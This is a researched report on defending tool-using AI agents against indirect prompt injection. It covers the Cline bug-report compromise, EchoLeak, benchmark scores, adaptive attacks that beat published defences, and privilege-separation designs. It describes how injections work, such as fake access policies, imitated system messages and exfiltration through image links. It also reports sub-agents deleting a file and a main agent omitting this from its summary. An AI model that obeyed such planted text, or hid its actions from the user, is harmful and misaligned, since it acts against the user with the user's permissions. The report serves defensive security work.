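# Treating retrieved documents as data rather than commands in tool-using AI agents

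## How text that an agent reads can turn into actions it takes

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can request actions and see their results. Each request is a tool call, which names an outside function, such as sending an email or opening a file, and supplies its arguments. People use agents to sort mail, book travel, pay bills and write software. Nearly all of that work involves text that someone other than the user wrote, and some of those writers may be hostile.

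Indirect prompt injection is an attack that plants instructions in content an agent will read while working for a user. The attacker can plant them in an email or a web page, without a login or any contact with the agent. If the attack works, the agent follows the attacker's instructions with the user's permissions. Software security has long dealt with a similar problem, in which a badly written website passes text from a search box to its database and the database runs it as a command. Since 2023, researchers have been applying remedies from software security to agents. They separate the component that reads from the component that acts, fix the plan before any data arrive, track where each value came from, or check every action against explicit rules. Each remedy depended on some condition in ordinary software that agents do not always meet.

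### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that most agents use. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager.

1. The program assembles the context, meaning all the text the model gets when it produces its next output. At first this holds a system message with the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request.
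2. The model produces an output. Its format tells the program whether it is a reply for the user or a tool call. Here it is a call to the function that fetches emails.
3. The program runs the function. The model itself can only ask.
4. The program appends the result, in this case the full text of the emails, to the context.
5. The model gets the longer context and produces its next output, perhaps a call to send the summary. The loop continues until the output is an ordinary reply.

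An attacker's email enters at step 4. Suppose it contains an instruction to send the newest message in the mailbox to an outside address. At step 5, that instruction is in the context a few paragraphs below the user's request, and the model computes its next output from both.

A conventional mail program stores the body of an email as the value of a variable, so the words in it can't become program statements. A language model has no such barrier. The program that calls the model tags each message with a role (system, user, assistant or tool), but it then joins everything into one string, and the tags are just more text in that string. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, describes trusted and untrusted components as forming a single stream of tokens, with no separation at the source. The model is useful because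 it is good at following requests in plain language, and that skill applies to any request in the stream.

In early tests, injected instructions worked more often when they seemed to come from the user. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tried several wordings of the same injected goals on GPT-4o, then a leading model. A demand to ignore earlier instructions worked about 5% of the time, while a note addressed to the model by name and presented as an important message from the user worked about 58% of the time. In a related test, getting the user's name wrong cut the success rate from 46% to 23%. Training has since made models much harder to fool. Willison, a software developer who has tracked these attacks for years, reports a 2026 contest in which some 6,000 attempts failed to extract a secret from an email assistant, though he adds that this doesn't guarantee a more sophisticated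 attacker would fail.

### Who is trusted, and with what

A threat model states what the attacker can do and what the defender may assume. The usual threat model for agents, which Costa and colleagues adopt, treats the user, the system message and the tool descriptions as trustworthy. The attacker writes some of the content that tools return, so trust in a tool's output depends on where the tool gets its data. A search of a company database returns trusted but confidential text, while a search of the public web returns public, untrusted text. The attacker cannot watch the exchange between program and model but can see the effects of some tool calls, such as an email arriving or a visit to a web page.

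Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, also treat tool names and descriptions as untrusted, since third parties may write them and they are in the context from the first step. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and treats the model itself as untrusted, so that a forbidden action should fail whether it results from an attack, a mistake or the model's own aims.

### Hijacked control flow and corrupted data flow

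An attacker can target an agent's control flow or its data flow. Control flow is which tool calls the agent makes, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow is which values go into which arguments of those calls.

In the example of the project summary, an email that makes the agent forward private messages to a stranger hijacks control flow, because the agent makes a call that the user never wanted. Corrupted data flow is harder to spot. Girrens and Wang give the case of a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice on which an attacker has put their own account number. The agent reads the invoice and makes one payment, as the user intended, but the money goes to the attacker. The invoice need not contain any instructions, so a filter that looks for them will find nothing. Fixing the list of tool calls in advance does not help either, because the agent makes the correct call with the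 wrong account number.

Delay makes both problems worse. If the agent stores the invoice on Monday and the user asks it on Tuesday to pay the invoice they discussed, the agent reads the attacker's text as part of its own records.

### From a bug report to a poisoned release

The best-documented attack so far hit Cline, an open-source AI coding tool with about five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to sort bug reports on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and its title went straight into the prompt of an agent that could run shell commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed this within days and alerted Cline on 1 January 2026. He writes in *Clinejection* (2026) that he got no reply to that alert or to several later messages.

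In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) reconstructs what happened next from public GitHub records. An unknown person found Khan's public test copy of the project and, on 28 January, filed a report against the real one. The report's title contained an instruction for the agent to install a helper package before continuing its work. The package contained a script that would download and run the attacker's code. About five minutes later, the attacker closed the report and changed its title to "user error".

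The agent's job had few permissions. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), it could read the code and write to bug reports. But it shared a cache, where GitHub stores files to speed up later runs, with the job that built Cline's nightly release. Code running in the agent's job could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then replace them with altered ones. When the nightly job loaded the altered files, the attacker's code would run with access to the credentials for publishing Cline.

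Khan went public on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within half an hour. Cline also began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong one for npm, a registry from which developers install software packages. On 17 February someone used the npm credential that still worked to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' machines. The release stayed up for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads.

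The incident could have been much worse, since OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Bargury thinks the evidence fits a demonstration better than a malicious campaign. The attacker's way in is also an inference. Khan called the bug-report agent the most obvious route but stopped short of calling it proven, while Bargury, who recovered the deleted report, is confident. If Bargury is right, the attacker hijacked the agent's control flow in a way the usual threat model doesn't cover. That model assumes the prompt contains only trusted text, but the maintainers had pasted a stranger's words into it. A defence that distrusted only tool results would have let those words through.

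An agent without a shell can also do damage. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw that the security firm Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email from outside sat in the mailbox until the user asked Copilot a question and the search step pulled the email into the context. Copilot's answer then included an image link with confidential data in the address, and the user's software automatically fetched the image, which sent the data to the attacker's server. Copilot had no tool for sending email here, but displaying the answer was enough to leak the data. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and knew of no customers attacked this way.

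### Four tasks

Real incidents are too complicated for comparing designs, so this report uses four small tasks instead. Tasks A to C are based on Costa and colleagues, whose versions of A and B post to the chat service Slack. Task D is based on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, one of which asks the agent to pay a bill stored as a text file.

| Task | What the user asks for | What depends on text that others wrote |
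|---|---|---|
| A | Forward the latest three emails to a colleague | The content of the forwarded message |
| B | Summarise the latest three emails and send the summary to a colleague | The content of the summary |
| C | Add a meeting to the calendar if one of the latest three emails asks for one | Whether to add anything; the date, time and guests |
| D | Read a file and do what it says | The actions themselves, and every value in them |

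For Task A, a programmer could write both tool calls, one to read and one to send, before opening the mailbox, so no model has to read the emails. Task B needs the same two calls, but a model must read the emails to summarise them, and a hostile email might, for instance, get it to return an empty summary.

Task C is data-dependent, meaning that nobody can know the correct sequence of actions before reading the data. It also lets an attacker influence the agent through an ordinary request. A stranger who wants an entry in the user's calendar can ask for a meeting, and the agent will add one as part of its job.

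Task D is difficult because the user has told the agent to follow instructions in a file, so finding instructions there doesn't indicate an attack. A genuine bill differs from an attack in who wrote it and whether the user would approve the payment, but the agent may not be able to determine either from the text.

### How AgentDojo keeps score

Most measurements of these designs come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. Researchers still use it. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models on it. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four simulated applications: 40 in an office workspace (email, calendar and files), 21 in Slack, 20 in travel booking and 16 in banking. Each application contains made-up data that the agent's tools can read and change. Some fields, such as the body of an email,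 can hold the attacker's text.

The attacker also has goals, such as getting a security code out of the mailbox or moving as much money as possible to an outside account. The first release had 27 of these goals. Pairing each one with every user task in the same application gave 629 test cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that there are now more than 900.

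After each run, a short program checks what happened, for example whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because an injection that worked on the agent might also work on the judge. The attack success rate is the share of attempted injections in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes, measured with and without an attack. In 2024, GPT-4o had an attack success rate of 48%, and its utility was 69% without an attack and 50% under attack.

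Attack success rate and task completion rate mean little on their own. An agent that does nothing, for example, has an attack success rate of zero. In the 2024 results, fewer than 1% of injections succeeded against the model Command R+, but it completed only a quarter of the user's tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weak models often cannot carry out the attacker's goal even when they try to follow the injected instructions.

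An attack success rate covers only the attacks that testers tried, and an adaptive attack, designed against the particular defence in place, may succeed far more often. The checking code also makes mistakes. It counted 160 successful injections against an undefended agent that Costa and colleagues tested, but they confirmed only 152 when they checked the cases by hand. A bigger limitation is that AgentDojo states every attacker goal as an instruction to the agent, so its attack success rate mainly measures hijacked control flow rather than corrupted data flow. AgentDojo does not test, for example, a bill that contains no instructions but gives the wrong account number.

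## Separating instructions from data inside the model

Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up their orders by surname. A careless programmer builds the database query by pasting whatever the customer types between two quotation marks. For a customer who types `Smith`, the database gets this command, in the query language SQL:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

An attacker types `' OR '1'='1` instead, and the command becomes:

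`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = '' OR '1'='1'`

The attacker's first quotation mark closes the one the programmer opened, so the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since '1' always equals '1', the condition holds for every row, and the attacker gets everybody's orders.

A parameterised query prevents this attack. The programmer sends the command with a placeholder, `WHERE surname = ?`, and the database parses it into a fixed instruction to fetch the rows whose surname equals a value supplied later. The website sends what the customer typed only after this parsing is complete, so the database treats an attacker's text as a surname to search for and finds no match.

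Memory protection works in a similar way. In a classic buffer overflow, an attacker sends a program more input than it has room for and gets the processor to run part of that input as machine code. An operating system can mark the memory that holds input as non-executable, so the processor won't run anything stored there. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi et al., 2024) notes that all major operating systems have had this protection for more than 20 years.

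Both defences rely on a parser or processor that treats two kinds of input differently by rule, rather than looking for signs of an attack. The rule covers even inputs that nobody has thought of yet. It doesn't ensure that the data is true, so a parameterised query will store a false address as readily as a real one.

### The argument that a model has no such rule

Many security researchers think a language model cannot offer this kind of separation. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

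1. A language model takes a single stream of tokens, the word fragments in which it reads and writes.
2. Natural language has no grammar that marks some of those tokens as commands to the model and the rest as material to work on.
3. Training changes how likely the model is to follow a piece of text, but it does not install a rule.
4. So nobody can guarantee that the model will ignore an instruction in the data.

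*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns web developers not to expect a fix like the parameterised query. In its example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it. A database engine executes instructions and stores data, whereas a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C advises developers to assume that outsiders can get the model to misuse its privileges, and to limit those privileges. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a model may be the wrong tool. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them, and David C fears a similar wave of breaches.

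The next-token argument doesn't rule out separation, because a model that outputs one token at a time could still, in principle, ignore every command in a marked region. But there is no known way to check that a trained network with billions of parameters does so for every possible input. A programmer can verify that a parameterised query treats its inputs as data by reading how the database works. The conclusion therefore holds for existing models and methods, but nobody has shown that separation is impossible, and David C says only that there is "a good chance" of never getting a proper fix.

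### A score for separation

Zverev and colleagues wanted a definition of separation that researchers could measure. They treat a model as a function $g$ with two inputs, an instruction and some data, which returns a probability distribution over possible outputs. Take a task $s$, some data $d$, and a probe $x$, which is a short extra request. Put the probe in the data, then put it in the instruction, and compare the two output distributions:

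$$\text{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,D\big(g(s,\,x+d),\;g(s+x,\,d)\big)\,\big]$$

Here $D$ is a measure of how much two distributions differ, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many combinations of task, data and probe. A model that just concatenates its two inputs gives the same output whether the probe is in the instructions or the data, so it scores zero. A model scores high if it carries out the probe when it appears in the instructions but treats it only as text when it appears in the data.

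Nobody can directly compute how well a model separates instructions from data, because the model has far too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues instead wrote probes, which are requests whose answers can be recognized by a particular word. In one test, the model must judge whether a statement about a product launch is positive or negative, and the statement ends by asking what a group of crows is called. If the output contains "murder", the model has answered the probe. The practical score is the share of probes that the model leaves unanswered when they are in the data, counting only those it answers when they are in the instruction. Utility here is the share of all probes that it answers when they are in the instruction.

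The team ran 9,160 such cases on nine models. The table gives some of the separation scores, with utility in brackets.

| Model | No special measures | Best prompt found | Fine-tuned to separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21% (83%) | 95% (97%) | not tested |
| Llama 2, 7B | 44% (83%) | 63% (60%) | 93% (17%) |
| Average of seven open models | 38% (68%) | 53% (62%) | 96% (50%) |

The prompts in the middle column told the model which part to obey and which to treat as data. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better for the open models but also did them a lot of damage. Llama 2 came close to full separation largely because it became bad at following instructions anywhere. Larger models were no better at separation and often worse, perhaps because they can do the user's task and answer the probe in the same reply.

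GPT-4's 95% may be a weaker counterexample than it looks, because GPT-4 helped write the test cases. It still answered hundreds of probes despite instructions in its prompt to ignore them. The low scores in the first column are also a little unfair, because Zverev and colleagues put the data in the user's message, and developers train models to do what users ask.

A bigger problem with using the score as a security measure is that it averages over harmless probes, while an attacker looks for the one wording that works. A parameterised query protects against the worst input as well as it does against a typical one, and an average score cannot show that a model does the same.

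### Building the boundary in

The simplest attempts to separate instructions from data change only the prompt, not the model. Spotlighting, a set of techniques from Microsoft, marks the untrusted text and tells the model to treat it as data. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Markers give the prompt some structure, but the model respects it only as reliably as it follows any other instruction. If the markers are ordinary text, an attacker may also be able to type the closing marker, much as a quotation mark can end a string early in SQL injection.

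Developers can train a model to treat instructions and data differently. The instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024, trains a model to rank instructions by source, with the developer's system message at the top and text from tools at the bottom. StruQ, short for structured queries, uses reserved tokens to put instructions and data in separate blocks, and fine-tunes the model to obey only the instruction block. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers to the same input, which contains an injected instruction, so that it becomes more likely to do the user's task and less likely to obey the injection.

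All of these still feed the model a single stream. The word "delete" becomes the same list of numbers, called an embedding, whether the user or a stranger typed it, and the model has to work out which from the surrounding text. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives data tokens different embeddings by splitting each embedding's numbers into pairs and rotating each pair by 90 degrees, so that $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$. The surrounding program decides which tokens are data, for instance by counting everything in an email as data, so an attacker can't change a token's status by typing a marker. The researchers then fine-tuned the altered models on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks.

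Across six open models, separation scores rose by 12 to 44 percentage points over standard models that had markers and a warning prompt, and utility stayed about the same for nearly all of them. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injections hidden in text, but only from 45% to 36% on another. The change in embeddings seems to be the cause, because the model obeyed the injected words almost twice as often when they were given instruction embeddings instead.

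ASIDE undercuts the premise that a model must take in one undifferentiated stream, but the conclusion still stands. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with perfect accuracy at the first layer. The model therefore has information about which tokens are data from the start, yet it still carries out some of the injections. A processor with non-executable memory has a circuit that prevents it from running anything marked as data, whereas ASIDE relies on training to make the model respect the mark. The tests also covered only single exchanges and standard benchmark attacks, while an agent makes many calls in a row and a serious attacker adapts.

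### What happens when the attacker adapts

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences with methods adjusted to each one. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Ten are against prompt injection and two are against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output. The automated attacks run in a loop that proposes injections, scores the results and builds the next batch on the best ones. The researchers also held a contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

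The adaptive search succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defenses. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against a version of SecAlign for agents rose from 2% to 96%. StruQ failed in every case tested.

One injection that got past sandwiching was written as an access policy, under which the agent had to invite a stranger to the company's Slack before it could finish the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against that, because the injection presents the harmful step as part of the request. Successful attacks on StruQ often imitated a system message inside the data block. Another injection, which got past a separate model that scans for attacks, was a routine-looking note saying that company policy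 required staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain file. A scanner strict enough to catch that note would also block a lot of ordinary office mail.

MELON, a more elaborate defence, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the same tool calls appear in both runs, the data must have caused them. The search beat MELON 76% of the time, although it was not designed to attack MELON. When the attackers used their knowledge of how MELON works to add a line telling any system that was only summarising to ignore the instructions, the success rate rose to 95%.

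*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) collects similar results. Against the instruction hierarchy on GPT-4o-mini, existing attacks reached success values of 0.68 and 0.75 out of 1 on two benchmarks without any adaptation. Optimised attacks reached 0.88 against SecAlign on one benchmark but only 0.46 on another, so SecAlign retained some resistance. Researchers have done far less adaptive testing of defences outside the model.

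Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attackers plenty of computing power and feedback, including the scanners' confidence score on each attempt. Someone who sends a poisoned email to a stranger gets much less, which is a good reason not to read 95% as a forecast of real incidents. But the people in the contest also had limited information and feedback, and together they broke every case in the subset used to compare methods, while the automated search broke 69%.

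### How current models do

Models have become much more resistant since then, at least on the tests their makers report. In late 2025, a single strong attack from the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had rates as high as 92%. The rate for Opus 4.5 rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred.

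Narisetty and colleagues slightly overstate this when they describe it as a probability of failure that climbs toward certainty. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, and at least one of a hundred would succeed 99% of the time. The measured success rate rises much more slowly, probably because some of the test situations are much harder to break than others, so more attempts at those mostly fail. Still, if repeated attempts succeed 63% of the time, the model is not protected against someone who can keep trying.

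The setting matters at least as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat, citing the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, reports that none of 200 attempts worked in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards.

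Later models have improved further. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external injection benchmark from Gray Swan. For its sibling Claude Fable 5, Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the system card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, though Anthropic also found it more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

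These gains matter, though arguments about guarantees tend to overlook them. An agent that falls for one attack in two hundred will cause far fewer incidents than one that falls for half of them. ASIDE improves resistance without adding parameters, and the newer Claude models became more resistant while getting better at their work. Resistance also forces attackers to experiment, and David C points out that failed tool calls in the logs can then reveal an attack early. In Task B, a check on the tool call would miss a summary corrupted by a hostile email, because the message would still look normal and go to the right person, so the defense there depends mostly on the model's own resistance.

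Even the weaker measures have some use. Nasr and colleagues defeated every scanner they tried but still recommend scanners as a limited layer of defense that blocks unsophisticated attacks. Relying on any of these measures alone is risky at scale. An injection that works once in a thousand tries still takes over about a thousand agents if it reaches a million, and the attacker can revise it and send it again.

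### When the user wants the file obeyed

So far, the correct response to an instruction in the data has been to ignore it. In Task D, however, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The file might be a bill requesting a payment to the landlord.

In this case, the task $s$ is "do what the file says" and the probe $x$ is "pay the landlord". The agent should make the payment whether the probe is in the file or the user types it next to the request, so the two outputs should be nearly the same. Under the definition of separation, an agent that does exactly what its user wants therefore scores close to zero, like a model with no separation at all. An agent with a high score would read the bill without paying it.

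Zverev and colleagues can avoid this result because their score is an average over a chosen set of tasks, such as analysing or rewriting a text, in which the data are passive. The definition could also be defended on the grounds that the only instruction in Task D is the user's, and the bill is its input, much as a script is the input to the program that runs it. That seems right, but separation then gives no protection, because whatever is in the file has the user's authority. Similarly, a parameterised database query can carry text safely into a program, but it gives no protection if the program then runs that text as a command.

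Task D is more ordinary than it looks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that agents routinely take new instructions from tool descriptions and from add-on "skills", which are files explaining how to do a kind of job. The paper compares this to a web browser, which runs code from strangers. A site's owner can list the sources from which a page may load scripts, and the browser can confine outside content to a frame with fewer permissions. But an agent usually can't verify who wrote an instruction, and it has no reliable way, inside the model, to follow it with reduced permissions. Marking the bill as instruction or data would not establish who wrote it or whether the user would approve the payment.

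## Splitting the model that reads from the model that acts

If a developer can't stop a model from following instructions in what it reads, they can give its tools to a second model that reads nothing from outside. Software engineers call this privilege separation and have long used it in programs that face the internet. One part of the program holds the special permissions, while another handles outside input and has to request any action that needs those permissions from the first.

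### How OpenSSH does it

OpenSSH lets people log in to a computer over a network. Its server needs the powers of the superuser, an account with full control of the machine, because it has to check passwords and open sessions for every user. It also has to process data from strangers before it knows who they are. Originally one process did both jobs, so a bug in the code that handled network data could give a stranger control of the whole machine. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003), Provos, Friedl and Honeyman explain how they split that process.

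Each connection gets two processes. The child process handles all the network traffic. Before login it has no special permissions, and the operating system confines it to an empty directory. The parent process, called the monitor, keeps superuser privileges and waits for requests from the child. Every request carries a type number, which the monitor looks up in a short table. At the start of a connection the monitor accepts only two types, and some types only once. If the child sends a request that the table doesn't permit at that point, the monitor shuts down.

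The child never gets the server's private key. When it needs a signature, it sends the monitor the value to sign and gets the signature back. To log someone in, it passes the name and password to the monitor, which checks them against the password database. An attacker who takes over the child can send the monitor false information, but the monitor checks it against records the child cannot alter.

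After the split, about two thirds of the code, counting outside libraries, ran without special permissions. Provos and colleagues examined several serious flaws in earlier versions and concluded that the split would have contained them. One was in a compression library, so no review of OpenSSH's own code would have found it. The split added almost no time to logins. OpenSSH's documentation now describes privilege separation as mandatory.

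This works because the requests are few and simple enough for a small program to check. The interface is also the obvious next target, since an attacker who controls the child can send malformed requests to try to trigger a bug in the monitor.

### Two models and a controller

Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) proposes a similar split for agents. The planner receives the user's request and selects tool calls. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, and has no tools. Willison advises developers to assume this model could "go rogue at any moment".

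The controller, an ordinary program with no language model, sits between the two models. It runs the tools, calls the models and stores the results in variables, names such as `VAR1` that each stand for a piece of text. The planner can put a variable's name into a tool call without receiving the text. The controller inserts the text only when it runs the call.

In Task B, the agent must summarise the latest three emails and send the summary to a colleague whose address the user has typed.

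| Step | Component | Receives | Returns or does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | The user's request and the list of tools | Calls for the latest three emails, to be stored as `VAR1` |
| 2 | Controller | The planner's call | Fetches and stores the emails; tells the planner only that `VAR1` is ready |
| 3 | Planner | The notice about `VAR1` | Requests a run of the quarantined model with the prompt "Summarise these emails: `VAR1`" |
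| 4 | Quarantined model | The prompt, with the full emails in place of `VAR1` | Writes a summary |
| 5 | Controller | The summary | Stores it as `VAR2`; tells the planner only that `VAR2` is ready |
| 6 | Planner | The notice about `VAR2` | Calls for an email to the colleague's address with `VAR2` as the body |
| 7 | Controller | The planner's call | Puts the summary in place of `VAR2` and sends the email |

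Suppose one of the three emails contains an instruction to send the newest message in the mailbox to an outside address. No model reads this instruction until step 4, when the quarantined model may well follow it. But that model can only produce text, which the controller stores regardless of its content. The controller takes tool calls only from the planner, so even a correctly formatted tool call from the quarantined model would end up as odd text in the colleague's email.

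### Sub-agents that look separate

Many agents already use more than one model. For example, a main agent might send a sub-agent to read a long web page and report back. This resembles the dual-LLM pattern but lacks its protection if the report enters the main agent's context as free text, because an attacker can put text on the page that gets the sub-agent to include an instruction in its report. Willison warns against this kind of chaining.

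In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) measured how easily an attacker can control what the reader passes on. They used one instance of GPT-5.2 to read bug reports and another to fix the bugs, with only short messages passing from reader to fixer. When a bug report told the reader to copy out a message the attacker had prepared, the reader did so every time.

The problem is worse if the sub-agent also keeps its tools. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which a user asked for Python advice from a page that also contained an instruction to delete a file. The sub-agent that fetched the page deleted the file. A second sub-agent, assigned to verify the work, read the page and carried out the same deletion. The main agent accepted both reports and gave the user a confident summary that didn't mention the deletion.

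This protection depends on giving the reader no tools and using ordinary software to keep its text away from the planner, so counting an agent's models is a poor way to tell whether it is protected. The separation is easy to get wrong. For example, it would fail if the controller passed the planner a tool's error message that quoted an email. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad", partly because one such mistake in a new feature would undo the protection.

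### What the attacker can still do

If the developer builds the split correctly, untrusted text cannot determine which tools are called. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses the pattern in a formal model with computer-checked proofs. In that formal model, an injection cannot add a tool call and can only make one of the answers wrong from the quarantined model, which reads the untrusted text. This holds no matter how susceptible the quarantined model is to injections, a guarantee that training against injections cannot provide.

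This design depends on the user's request containing no untrusted text. A user who pastes a paragraph from a hostile website gives it straight to the planner. Cline's maintainers made a similar mistake when they put the titles of strangers' bug reports into their agent's prompt.

A wrong answer from the quarantined model can be enough to cause harm. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) describes a flaw in his pattern that researchers at Google DeepMind had pointed out. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner can't read the notes, so it has the quarantined model extract both. An attacker who can write in the notes can get the quarantined model to return a different address. The agent then makes the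 calls the planner intended, in the right order, but sends the document to the attacker. Task B avoids this only because the user typed the address.

The quarantined model can also leak whatever the planner gives it. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent gives it the user's private notes along with an email from the attacker and asks it to write a reply. Instructions injected in the email make the model quote the notes, and the planner, which can't see the reply, sends it. A developer can avoid this leak by never giving the quarantined model secrets and untrusted text together, but some replies need both.

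An attacker can also mislead the person who reads the output. A hostile email in Task B can make the summary omit a deadline or invent one, and the colleague has no reason to doubt it. If the agent shows the summary to the user instead, the attacker can use it to try to trick the user directly. Willison imagines a summary in which the attacker includes the user's data in scrambled form and promises a funny picture of a monkey to anyone who pastes it into a certain website. He also recommends that assistants show links and images only from approved addresses, on sites that an attacker can't use to collect the data.

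### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, list the dual-LLM pattern as one of six. They think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable security guarantees, so each pattern makes the agent somewhat less flexible. In all six, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The patterns differ considerably in how much influence they leave the attacker.

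| Pattern | How it works | What untrusted text can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never gets the results | No later action, because results don't return to the model |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | The contents of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer; a further step combines the answers | The answer about that one document |
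| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted text only through variables | The text stored in the variables |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a complete program before any data arrive | The values that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The program removes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into a query | The query, but not the wording of the final answer |

Context minimisation differs from the others because it mainly protects a business from its customers. In the paper's example, a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount, but the chatbot no longer has the customer's message in its context when it writes the quote.

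How much harm an attacker can do by influencing contents depends on the tools. An agent that plans to find some files and move them could, after reading a hostile file, find confidential ones and move them to a public drive. Map-reduce limits the attacker much more. If a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, the attacker can at most get the hostile file sent to the accounts department, which they could also have done by writing a fake invoice.

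Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that in an email assistant, a hijacked quarantined model could hide private data in a reply using invisible characters. It could also insert a new injection into the reply, aimed at a coworker's agent. A user who checks the draft before sending it might notice neither.

### Is the message as narrow as in OpenSSH?

In OpenSSH, the exposed process makes requests and the monitor decides whether to grant them. In the dual-LLM pattern, the planner makes the requests, and the quarantined model can't request an action. The planner is told only that a variable is ready, which is a narrower message than any in OpenSSH. OpenSSH's approach therefore still works for the choice of tools.

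Splitting the models doesn't protect what goes into the calls. The controller will copy a summary of any length and wording into an email, with nothing to check it against. OpenSSH's monitor can look up a password, but no database contains the correct summary of three emails. The controller can't check Bob's address either, unless the user already has it in a contact list that the attacker can't edit.

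A developer can narrow this route for some tasks. For a tool that screens CVs, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that the planner write the summary as a template with blanks for details such as how many more years of experience one candidate has than the others. Quarantined models then supply only the numbers. An applicant can still get a false number into the summary but can't change its wording.

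The route to the planner has the opposite problem, because it is often too narrow. In Task C, the planner has to know whether any email contains a meeting request, but it can't learn this from a variable it can't read. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025), which applies the OpenSSH idea to agents, gives the example of an agent that fixes bugs. Strangers write the bug reports, so the planner isn't allowed to read them and has to guess what is broken.

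Hu and colleagues measured this on 232 real bug reports to which they had added malicious instructions. An undefended agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs and obeyed the injected instruction 97% of the time. With a strict split, in which the reader could send nothing to the agent doing the repairs, both figures fell to zero. Willison's design is less strict because it has variables, but a variable would be little help to an agent that has to understand the bug.

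Developers can loosen the split by letting through a few kinds of restricted answer, such as yes or no, or one of a fixed set of categories. Hu and colleagues went further and allowed free-text hints of up to 100 characters, which a separate detector screened for injections. The agent then fixed 62.5% of the bugs, and none of the standard attacks worked. When the researchers designed attacks against this setup, malicious hints got past the detector in 57 of the 232 cases, and the agent carried out the attacker's instruction in 11 of those, or 4.7% of all cases. None of the 11 attacks worked again in five reruns each, so luck played a part, but an attacker can get more chances by filing more bug reports.

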